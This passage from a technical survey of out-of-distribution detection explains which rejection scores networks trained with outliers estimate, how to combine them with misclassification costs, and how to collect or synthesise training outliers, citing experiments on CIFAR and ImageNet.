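| Energy margins | Outliers | New loss terms; same outputs, but logits on a new scale | Weight λ, two margins |
| Confidence branch | None, but needs some training mistakes | One extra branch; correct answers mixed in during training | Budget for hints |
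| Domain-Regularized Module | None | New last layer with a divisor | Upper limit on the divisor |
| Logit normalisation | None | Rescaled logits in the loss; same outputs | Temperature τ |
| One-class detectors on several layers | None | A detector on each chosen layer; fine-tuning of the network | Weight λ, shape of the boundaries |

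## What the trained network estimates, and which score to use

The losses that use outliers in training look quite different, but networks trained with them detected unknown images about equally well. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain much of this by working out what each network would output after a perfect fit to unlimited data. Every output is a formula in $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that an input is known, and $p(y\mid x,i)$, its class probabilities if it is. Some of the formulas differ, which affects which inputs a system rejects first.

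### What each loss would give with a perfect fit

With a perfect fit, the output for each input can be set independently, so we can minimise the expected loss one input at a time. Of the training examples at x, a share $p(i\mid x)$ are known inputs and the rest are outliers. These shares depend on the outlier weight λ, which acts as the ratio $p(o)/p(i)$. Setting λ to 1 amounts to assuming that known inputs and outliers are equally common. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, which amounts to assuming that two thirds of all inputs are known.

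The detector head is the easiest case. If it outputs q, its expected loss at x is $-p(i\mid x)\log q-(1-p(i\mid x))\log(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=p(i\mid x)$, so the head's output is the score

$$s_1(x)=p(i\mid x)$$

The energy loss leads to the same ranking by another route. Between the two margins, the expected penalty is $p(i\mid x)(E-m_{\text{in}})^2+(1-p(i\mid x))(m_{\text{out}}-E)^2$, which is smallest at

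$$E(x)=p(i\mid x)\,m_{\text{in}}+(1-p(i\mid x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

The best energy is an average of the two margins, weighted by how likely the input is to be known. With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, an input that is 90% likely to be known should have an energy of −21.2, and one that is 60% likely should have −15.8. The class probabilities don't constrain the energy, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax output.

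A background class puts everything into one softmax. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so the background class gets $1-p(i\mid x)$ and each known class gets $p(i\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,i)$. Developers can then choose between two scores. One minus the background probability is $s_1$. The highest probability among the known classes is

$$s_2(x)=p(i\mid x)\,\max_y p(y\mid x,i)$$

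A network with a detector head can also produce $s_2$, by multiplying the head's output by the top class probability.

The confidence loss takes one more step. Known inputs at x have the target $p(k\mid x,i)$ on average, and outliers have the target 1/K for every class. If the network predicts $q_k$, the expected loss is

$$-p(i\mid x)\sum_{k}p(k\mid x,i)\log q_k-(1-p(i\mid x))\sum_{k}\tfrac1K\log q_k=-\sum_k t_k\log q_k$$

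$$t_k=p(i\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,i)+\frac{1-p(i\mid x)}{K}$$

The $t_k$ add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an ordinary cross-entropy with the $t_k$ as its targets. To minimise it while keeping the sum of the $q_k$ at 1, the ratio $t_k/q_k$ must be the same for every class. Both sets add up to 1, so that ratio is 1 and $q_k=t_k$. The MSP of this network is therefore

$$s_3(x)=p(i\mid x)\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,i)-\frac1K\Big]+\frac1K$$

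This equals $s_2(x)+(1-p(i\mid x))/K$, so the confidence loss spreads the probability that the input is unknown equally over the known classes.

### When the scores disagree

An energy of −21.2 and a probability of 90% are on different scales, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse: two scores that have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions must order all inputs the same way. If the known distribution consists of a single input and the unknown distribution of another, AUROC is 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on which input scores higher or whether they tie. Two scores with the same AUROC must therefore order those two inputs the same way. Scores with the same order also have the same FPR95. The energy loss and the detector head yield scores with the same order, whereas $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$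 can order the same inputs differently.

A classifier of cats and dogs has K = 2 classes. Input C is a dim photograph that almost certainly shows a cat or a dog, but it is hard to say which. Input D is a blurry shape that may not be an animal, but if it is a cat or a dog, it is probably a dog.

| Input | $p(i\mid x)$ | Top class probability | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
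| D | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Only $s_3$ puts D ahead. D has a 40% chance of being unknown, and half of that goes to "dog", which raises D's score from 0.51 to 0.71. C gains only 0.05 in the same way.

If the system only needs to detect whether an input belongs to the known classes, for example to show developers which requests their product can't handle, $s_1$ gives the right order. If the system will act on the predicted class, $s_2$ makes more sense, because it is the probability that the input is known and the prediction is right. It gives the best order when all wrong answers are equally bad, whether the input was known or not, and all rejections are equally bad. The order from $s_3$ would be right if answering an unknown input were only $1-1/K$ times as bad as a mistake on a known one. With two classes that is half as bad, which few developers would choose on purpose. With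 a hundred classes it is 99% as bad, and $s_3$ is close to $s_2$. If their probabilities stayed the same, C and D would tie under $s_3$ with ten classes, and C would rank higher with more. In the CIFAR experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues, average FPR95 differed between $s_2$ and $s_3$ by about a tenth of a percentage point at most.

However, Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case where $s_3$ fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. Half of the photographs show the national side, which identifies the country, and half show the common side, which is the same for every country. The training outliers are poker chips. With 20 countries, a photograph of the common side has a known-input probability of 100% and a top class probability of 5%, so $s_3$ is 5%. A poker chip has a known-input probability of 0%, so $s_3$ is also 5%. A network trained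 with the confidence loss can't distinguish the two, however much training data it has, because the same output minimizes the loss on both. The other scores separate them: $s_1$ is 100% for the coin and 0% for the chip, and $s_2$ is 5% for the coin and 0% for the chip.

Changing the outlier weight λ can also change the order of inputs under $s_2$ and $s_3$, though not under $s_1$. It raises or lowers every value of $p(i\mid x)$ without reordering them, but it can reorder their products with the class probability. If λ drops from 1 to 0.5, $p(i\mid x)$ rises to 0.95 for C and 0.75 for D. Their $s_2$ scores become 0.57 and 0.64, so D now ranks above C.

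### The training outliers decide what "unknown" means

No score separates known inputs from one particular kind of unknown input better than the density ratio $p(x\mid i)/p(x\mid o)$, and $s_1$ ranks inputs in the same order as that ratio. But the training outliers are only a substitute for the unknown inputs users will send, and if the two have different distributions, $s_1$ is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

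Density estimation shows how badly this can go. A natural way to detect unknown inputs is to model how probable each input is under the known distribution and flag the improbable ones. Uniform noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1, has a density of 1 everywhere. A detector trained with noise as its outliers would therefore learn

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x\mid i)+\lambda}$$

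This rises whenever $p(x\mid i)$ rises, so the two methods rank inputs identically. A perfect density model is therefore as good at detection as a perfect detector trained on noise. We have little reason to expect that learning to tell photographs from noise will help to tell cats from bottles. Some methods divide the density by that of a second model, trained for example on images with some pixels changed. By the same algebra, this is equivalent to a detector that uses those altered images as outliers.

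A less extreme mismatch also hurts detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with only house numbers as outliers, its detector head had an FPR95 of 0% on house numbers but an average of 73% on other unknown inputs. With $s_2$ from the same network, the average fell to 46%. Much of the improvement came from uniform noise, all of which was accepted as in-distribution under $s_1$ and none under $s_2$. With a background class, $s_1$ did better on CIFAR-10, at 54% against 63% for $s_2$.

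Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when developers don't know what unknown inputs will look like. An input needs both a high $p(i\mid x)$ and a clear class to score well under $s_2$, so the classifier can still catch some unknown inputs that the detector mistakes for known ones. However, $s_2$ is not optimal when the training outliers match those encountered in use, because it also lowers the scores of ambiguous known inputs. The background-class result suggests treating the recommendation as a precaution. Bitterwolf and colleagues leave open whether $s_2$ is ever fundamentally worse than $s_3$.

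All of these equivalences assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, and real networks can be far from both. The density result is an example. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two density models with a detector trained on noise, and all three separated CIFAR-10 images from noise perfectly. On house numbers, the density models had AUROCs of 7% and 21%, and the detector had 71%. On photographs of classrooms, the density models had 89% and 83%, and the detector had 35%. The methods should agree in theory, but they had learned almost nothing about real images outside CIFAR-10, so their scores on those images depended on incidental details of architecture and training.

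The formulas also don't define an output for inputs so unlike both the known inputs and the outliers that both densities are zero, because $p(i\mid x)$ is then zero divided by zero. The network still outputs a number, which depends on its inductive bias, meaning how its design and training lead it to generalise.

The theory also doesn't explain the main benefit of joint training. With a perfect fit, the class outputs of a network with a detector head would equal $p(y\mid x,i)$, exactly as in an ordinary classifier, so sharing layers could bring no benefit. Yet on CIFAR-10, sharing layers made the class probabilities much better at detection, because the network learned better features from limited data. The theory is therefore a good guide to what each score means, but not to how well a particular network will estimate it.

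### Rejecting likely mistakes as well as unknown inputs

A system that acts on its predictions may need to reject both unknown inputs and known inputs that it would probably misclassify. Researchers call this selective classification with OOD detection. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the best rule from three penalties. The penalty is $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a known input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an unknown one, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ for misclassifying a known one. Correct answers and correct rejections have no penalty. Only the relative sizes of the penalties matter, so they are scaled to add up to 1.

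Let $s_{\text{sc}}$ be the top class probability $\max_y p(y\mid x,i)$, and let $s_{\text{ood}}$ be the density ratio $p(x\mid i)/p(x\mid o)$. Rejecting x has an expected cost of $c_{\text{in}}\,p(x\mid i)$. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of $(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-s_{\text{sc}})\,p(x\mid i)+c_{\text{out}}\,p(x\mid o)$. The system should reject when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by $p(x\mid i)$ gives the rule:

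$$\text{reject if}\quad(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-s_{\text{sc}})+\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{ood}}}>c_{\text{in}}$$

If known and unknown inputs are equally common, C's 90% corresponds to a density ratio of 9 and D's 60% to a ratio of 1.5. With $c_{\text{in}}$ at 0.25, the left-hand side comes out as follows:

| $c_{\text{out}}$ | Cost of a wrong answer on a known input | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
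| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.18, accept | 0.32, reject |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.29, reject | 0.14, accept |

D's doubtful origin is the bigger problem if accepting an unknown input is worse than making a mistake on a known one, and C's ambiguity is the bigger problem if the reverse is true.

Two special cases predate this work. Setting $c_{\text{out}}$ to zero leaves a threshold on the top class probability, which Chow proved optimal in 1970 for classifiers that receive only known inputs, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) recounts. Setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}$ to 1 removes the penalty for misclassifying known inputs and leaves a threshold on the density ratio, which is $s_1$.

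The other two scores also fit the rule. When known and unknown inputs are equally common, $1/p(i\mid x)=1+1/s_{\text{ood}}$, so the condition $s_2>t$ becomes $(1-s_{\text{sc}})+t/s_{\text{ood}}<1-t$, which is the acceptance rule for $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1/2$. The same steps for $s_3$ give $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=(K-1)/(2K-1)$, or one third for two classes. Choosing one of these scores therefore implicitly sets the weight of misclassifying a known input relative to the other two errors.

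The share of inputs that are unknown in use also matters. Narasimhan and colleagues average over known and unknown inputs separately, so their costs have to account for this share. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) include it explicitly in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, where they multiply the density term by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, with π as the share of unknown inputs. The factor is 1 if half of all inputs are unknown and 0.05 if 5% are.

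Costs are hard to estimate, and a company may find it easier to set limits. Franc and colleagues also consider a system that must accept at least a given share of known inputs and at most a given share of unknown ones, while making as few mistakes as possible on the known inputs it accepts. The best score again adds a multiple of $1/s_{\text{ood}}$ to the probability of a mistake. In a synthetic example, the system had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. Class uncertainty alone could not meet these limits. The error rate on accepted known inputs was 15.7% with the density ratio alone and 13.3% with the best combination of the two.

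An ordinary classifier supplies only the first half of the rule, and leaving out the second half can reverse the decision. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of being unknown, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. A perfect classifier of cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 90%, because its probabilities cover only those two classes. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any threshold on MSP, there are distributions for which the resulting decisions differ from those of the best rule.

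### Estimating the two halves

A network with a detector head provides both halves of the rule. With equal weights on known inputs and outliers, the density ratio is $p(i\mid x)/(1-p(i\mid x))$. A background class provides the same information, and so does an energy-trained network once the two margins are used to convert its energy back to a probability. A network trained with the confidence loss does not, because its output already mixes the two halves, as in the coin example. If costs may change later, this favors the first three designs, because the company can put the new costs into the rule without retraining.

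Narasimhan and colleagues tested a jointly trained version on CIFAR-100. Its outliers came from an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown images, similar to what a company might log from real use. The detector then learns how each input's density in the mixture compares with its density among known inputs, so they correct for the known share m:

$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{ood}}}=\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)/p(x\mid i)-m}{1-m}$$

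If 90% of the inputs in the mixture are known and the ratio on the right is 1.5, the corrected value is 6. The correction also multiplies any error in the estimated ratio by ten, so a mixture with few unknown inputs is hard to use.

They measured weighted error over a range of rejection rates, counting an accepted unknown input three times as much as a mistake on a known one. When the unknown images in training came from the same dataset as those in the test, joint training gave the lowest weighted error on five of seven datasets. When they came from different datasets, joint training was best in only three of ten comparisons. In the other seven, the same rule did best with a density score that needed no outliers. The share of unknown images in the mixture also differed between these experiments (10% and 90%), so the mismatch between datasets may not explain the whole change.

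The rule works well only when its inputs are good. On ImageNet, one version that used no outliers had a lower cost than every competing method on five of eight datasets. Another version, which used the size of the network's internal features as its density score, did worse than plain MSP on all eight.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a nearly optimal system from known inputs alone, however many it has. This is because the same known inputs are compatible with any distribution of unknown ones. Methods that use no outliers can still work well, but only if their built-in assumptions about unknown inputs hold.

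In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) ask only whether the prediction is right, not whether the input is known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is then the density of inputs that the classifier gets right divided by the density of those it gets wrong. $s_2$ ranks inputs in the same order as this ratio if every answer to an unknown input counts as wrong and $p(i\mid x)$ reflects the mix of inputs in use. Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by comparing an input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. They concentrate on covariate shift. Their method needs enough training mistakes to measure distances to, and large networks may make very few.

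*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a Llama-2 7B model trained to classify text as toxic, non-toxic or neither, with synthetic outliers for the third (background) class. On four difficult pairs of known and unknown text, rejecting inputs by the energy score barely reduced the error rate. Energy is equivalent to $s_1$ only if training has made it so, and even then it has no term for ambiguity between known classes.

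*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each of the two halves instead of adding them, and accepts an input only if it passes both. This can't beat the cost rule when the probabilities are exact, but it has an advantage with real scores, because a threshold works on any scale, whereas a sum makes sense only if both parts are in the right units. For example, an energy or a feature distance can rank inputs well without resembling a density ratio.

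Li and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly classified) with recall (the share of known inputs that are accepted and correctly classified). On CIFAR-100, MSP alone reached 67.4% with near-OOD images and 57.0% with far-OOD images. Adding the best second score for each raised these to 67.7% and 59.2%. They also retested Narasimhan and colleagues' rule with two density scores that need no outliers, and its F1 was practically the same as MSP's. The earlier gains may depend partly on penalizing accepted unknown inputs more heavily than misclassified known ones, since this F1 counts both errors equally.

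These F1 values use the best thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score can never lower them. Li and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 images as the unknown inputs and tested them on handwritten digits. Two scores still did better than the better single score (26.0% against 24.9%). Knowing which unknown inputs to expect would have helped more, since thresholds chosen on the digits themselves would have given 31.9%.

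Training the classifier better helped more than either. Li and colleagues' own recipe, which includes blending training images and averaging the network's weights over time, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, F1 rose to 70.7% for near-OOD and 61.4% for far-OOD images, partly because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes that need rejecting.

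## Finding or making outliers to train on

A detector trained on one kind of outlier may miss others, so developers must choose them carefully. Lee and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. The table shows the share of unknown images each classifier detected when trained without and with outliers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images.

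| Known classes | Training outliers | Caught: same source as the outliers | Caught: Tiny ImageNet | Caught: LSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% → 99.9% | 49.0% → 100% | 46.3% → 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.7% → 99.8% | 13.6% → 9.9% | 14.0% → 10.5% |

The house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers also detected every image from two sources that were absent from its training. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers became almost perfect at detecting house numbers but slightly worse at detecting other photographs. Testing it only on house numbers would have hidden this decline.

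### What known data cannot settle

Developers would not have to choose between finding and making outliers if known inputs were enough to train a detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when they are enough in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of detectors allows as the number of known examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration. If every possible pair is considered, no algorithm meets this standard unless its family of detectors has only one way to divide inputs into known and unknown.

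One reason is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 on a line, and unknown inputs between 1 and 3. A detector that accepts the overlap from 1 to 2 wrongly accepts half of the unknown inputs, while one that rejects it wrongly rejects half of the known ones. If 10% of inputs are unknown, accepting the overlap gives an error rate of 5% and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are unknown, the error rates swap. The known examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them cannot determine which detector is better.

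Removing the overlap does not rescue the learner. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for known and unknown inputs that never coincide, under three conditions:

- For every input, the family contains some detector that would reject it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is.
- There is no limit on how many distinct inputs a detector in the family may accept.

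Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification. It is not enough for out-of-distribution detection, because a finite sample of known inputs always leaves gaps, which may hold unknown inputs or known ones that the sample missed. For fully connected networks, when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 7,398 different values, so this helps little in practice. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the difficulty does not come from choosing a threshold.

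The result rules out only a single algorithm that works for all allowed distributions, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) looks for assumptions that would make detection possible. It first proves a stronger negative result: without overlap, learning can still fail even if the algorithm can keep drawing examples with no limit fixed in advance. But learning succeeds if known and unknown inputs are always more than some fixed distance τ apart. The algorithm can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known ones as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable when the densities are sufficiently smooth.

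Such a gap is implausible between the raw pixels of cat and fox images. Garov and Chaudhuri consider it more plausible in the internal features of a suitably trained network, and training on outliers is one way to create it. However, this training only teaches the network where the gap should be for inputs similar to those outliers.

### Diversity and closeness

Hendrycks and colleagues tried many sets of outliers when they developed Outlier Exposure (OE). In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when fewer of the inputs a detector flags are false alarms. With their mix of one unknown image to five known ones, guessing would score about 17%. Going from 10 classes to 30 raised AUPR from 78.5% to 85.1%, but going to 50 raised it only to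 85.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse outliers help. However, ten classes of CIFAR-100 contain 5,000 training images and thirty contain 15,000, so the amount of data may have grown along with the variety. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, where they trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with outliers from a thousand ImageNet categories. Performance stayed fairly stable when they removed images but kept all the categories, and fell markedly when they removed categories but kept the number of images fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, worked almost as well as their usual larger sample. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect a few examples from each of many categories.

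The outliers need not resemble the unknown inputs that arrive later. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with everyday photographs as outliers, then tested it on emojis and on letters from street signs. At the threshold that caught 95% of the emojis, this training reduced the share of house numbers wrongly flagged from 11.4% to 0.3%. For the letters, the share fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. House numbers are an easy case, though, because they are so uniform that a network can learn to distinguish them from other images with almost any kind of outlier.

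Closeness to the known data matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as outliers in text experiments, and detection improved significantly when they processed the sentences to look more like the known text. Without this step, the network could tell the outliers from the known text by superficial cues. Similarly, when they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new.

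Training on outliers close to the known data does not improve detection of every kind of unknown input either. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, which improved detection of the hardest unknown inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse. Yao and colleagues report a related pattern with 200 ImageNet classes as known and the other 800 as outliers. OE reduced FPR95 on near-OOD images from 70.4% to 59.1%, but on far-OOD images it rose from 54.5% to 55.0%. AUROC on the far-OOD images did improve, from 88.8% to 90.5%, so the outliers helped there too, but not at the threshold used for FPR95.

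### Why diversity should help

Yao and colleagues support the case for diversity with an upper bound on a detector's error in use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of M training examples,

$$\mathrm{error}(h)\le \hat\epsilon(h)+\epsilon(h,h_{\text{aux}})+\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon(h',h_{\text{ood}})+\mathcal R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta$$

The first term is the detector's error on its training data. The second measures how far the detector is from $h_{\text{aux}}$, a detector that does as well as possible on known inputs and training outliers. Successful training brings this term close to zero. $\mathcal R$ measures the flexibility of the family of detectors, the square root shrinks as the training set grows, and β is a constant that depends on the best achievable detectors.

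The third term is the one that diversity affects. It is the largest disagreement between $h_{\text{ood}}$ and any detector in $\mathcal H_{\text{aux}}$, where $h_{\text{ood}}$ is a detector that is ideal on the real unknown inputs and $\mathcal H_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of all detectors that are ideal on the training outliers. More examples of the same kinds of outlier do not remove this disagreement.

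If the classifier of cats, dogs and horses has only bottles as training outliers, "reject anything made of glass" and "reject anything without fur" both separate the animals from the bottles perfectly, but the first rule would accept an apple. If we add wooden chairs to the outliers, the glass rule wrongly accepts them and drops out of $\mathcal H_{\text{aux}}$. Adding more kinds of outliers can only remove members from the set, so the worst remaining member can't get worse.

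The theorem proves less than the "Provably" in the title suggests. It lowers an upper bound on the error, but the error itself may not change, because a network trained only on bottles might have learned the fur rule anyway. Yao and colleagues also define one set as more diverse than another only if it contains everything in the other plus new categories. The theorem therefore can't be used to compare bottles with chairs, or to decide whether to replace half of the bottles with chairs when the total number of images is fixed. Their experiment with a fixed number of images is better evidence for that decision.

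### Stretching a fixed set of outliers

New categories are hard to collect, so Yao and colleagues blend existing outliers. Their method, diverseMix, trains on $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two outliers and λ is now the share of the first image. It draws λ at random, but favours whichever outlier currently looks more like a known input to the network. The idea is that the network has already learned to reject the other one. On CIFAR-100, blending without this preference gave an FPR95 of 12.6%, and adding it reduced the figure to 8.5%. Altering single outliers with noise, masking or colour changes gave between 19% and 24%, which fits the view that new content matters more than new appearance.

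Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two classes, such as a bottle and a chair, belongs to neither, but their theorem's guarantee also requires the blend to lie outside every other known class. This requirement usually holds for photographs of objects, but it could fail for spectra or sensor readings, where the average of two faults might look like normal operation.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the outliers in a different way. They start from a bound on the expected loss of a network trained with n known examples and m outliers, where λ is again the outlier weight:

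$$R(\hat w)\le \min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big]+\lambda L\,W(D_{\text{ood}},D_{\text{aux}})+O\!\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt n}\right)+O\!\left(\tfrac1{\sqrt m}\right)$$

The minimum is the best loss the network could reach on known inputs and training outliers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the real unknown inputs and the training outliers, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change as an input moves. The last two terms vanish with enough data, but W does not, because adding more outliers of the same kind, such as bottles, does not bring them closer to unknown inputs such as apples.

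Their remedy, called DAL, trains against the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the outliers. In the bound, this replaces W with W − ρ, or with zero if ρ is larger. The search would be impossible over all distributions, but a known mathematical result turns it into a separate search around each outlier. One training step goes as follows:

1. The network computes the internal features of a batch of outliers, and the algorithm adds a tiny random shift to each.
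2. In ten small steps, it changes each shift to make the classifier more confident about the outlier, minus a penalty γ for the size of the shift.
3. If the average shift is larger than ρ, it raises γ, and if it is smaller, it lowers γ.
4. It trains the network towards uniform probabilities on the shifted features, together with the usual loss on known inputs.

A large ρ covers more unknown inputs but makes the task harder, because some of the shifted outliers come to resemble known inputs. Training could fail entirely when both ρ and the step size were very large. W depends on unknown inputs that nobody has seen, so the theory can't be used to set ρ, and Wang and colleagues tuned it on held-out data instead. Compared with OE on the same outliers, DAL reduced average FPR95 from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100, but only from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10, where OE's rate was already low.

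### Generating outliers with a second network

Before OE, Lee and colleagues proposed training without real outliers. They motivated this with a two-dimensional example in which a small network, trained with the confidence loss, learned to tell apart two clusters of points inside a square from −50 to 50 on each axis. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the network remained overconfident in regions around the clusters. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the clusters and gave even probabilities everywhere else, including the outer area where it had seen no outliers.

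The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the same 100 points covered it about six times as densely. Lee and colleagues note that more outliers over the whole square would also have worked. But each added dimension multiplies the density ratio by 2.5, so in a hundred dimensions it would be about 10^40, and covering the whole space would be infeasible. Sampling only near the known data avoids this problem, if those outliers are enough. The experiment used two clusters on a plane, so it can't establish whether a boundary learned from nearby outliers extends outwards as neatly in a deep network trained on real images.

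To make outliers near the known data, they adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator G, which turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The version by Lee and colleagues adds the classifier as a third player, and training repeats three updates:

1. **Discriminator.** Raise $\log D(x)+\log(1-D(G(z)))$, so that D gives real known images a high probability and generated images a low one.
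2. **Generator.** Lower $\log(1-D(G(z)))+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid G(z)))$. The first term rewards images that D takes for real, and the second rewards images on which the classifier's probabilities are close to uniform.
3. **Classifier.** Lower the confidence loss, with G's images as the outliers and β as their weight.

The generator's two terms pull in opposite directions. Here are three invented images for the cat, dog and horse classifier, with β = 1:

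| Generated image | $D$ | Class probabilities | First term | Second term | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing cat | 0.90 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −2.30 | 1.30 | −1.00 |
| Something between a cat and a dog | 0.80 | 45%, 45%, 10% | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.41 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The hybrid has the lowest loss, so training pushes the generator towards images at the edge of the known classes. Lee and colleagues' argument that the procedure is guaranteed to converge fails because it assumes every update lowers the same objective, but the discriminator's update raises it. GANs are also hard to train in practice.

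In the original tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the method raised the share of LSUN scenes that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected from 14.0% to 39.1%. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, however, those tests used a separate network for each kind of unknown image, tuned using samples of that kind. Hendrycks and colleagues instead ran the published code with its default settings and tested one network on all the kinds of unknown image. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network with OE. The table uses their version of FPR95, which measures false alarms on known images.

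| Known classes | Ordinary classifier | With the GAN | With the GAN, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN made this measure worse but raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Real outliers brought a much larger gain on both datasets. The comparison dates from 2018 and used a type of GAN that could not reliably generate larger images or text, so it is weak evidence of what a modern generator could do.

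### Outliers made from features

Later methods, such as Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS, 2022), create artificial outliers among the network's internal features instead of generating whole images. Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS, 2023) samples them near the boundaries of the known classes. These outliers take little computation because only the last part of the network has to process them. A diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, can turn such features into pictures. This takes far more computation, but developers can look at the pictures and remove any that show a known class.

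Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, reran VOS and NPOS on CIFAR-10. With MSP scoring, both had an AUROC of 87.6% on near-OOD images, compared with 88.0% for an ordinary classifier and 94.9% for OE, which trains on real outliers. Abrahao therefore investigated why real outliers work so much better, and concluded that OE works mainly by calibrating the boundary of the known classes rather than by covering the range of possible unknown inputs.

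The evidence comes from the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Abrahao measured how closely the direction of each outlier's features matched the average direction of the nearest known class, where a cosine of 1 means a perfect match. He then trained with OE on one group of outliers at a time:

| Training outliers | Number | Near-OOD AUROC | Accuracy on known images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.0% | 95.2% |
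| Cosine 0.5–0.7 | 1,289 | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| Cosine 0.7–0.85 | 15,526 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Cosine above 0.85 | 13,035 | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.1% | 94.2% |

The closest group alone did slightly better than the full set. But the furthest group had a tenth as many images, and its sharp loss of accuracy suggests that something else went wrong in that run. Abrahao acknowledges the unequal sizes and calls the result qualitative. The middle group also counts against his reading, because it shares no images with the closest group yet produces almost the whole gain by itself. The closest outliers are therefore sufficient but not necessary. The scores are also for near-OOD images, where close outliers should help most.

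He also found that the outliers' features matched those of near-OOD test images almost exactly, in both length and direction. Some of this match may reflect a common source, since the outliers and Tiny ImageNet, which is part of that test, both come from ImageNet.

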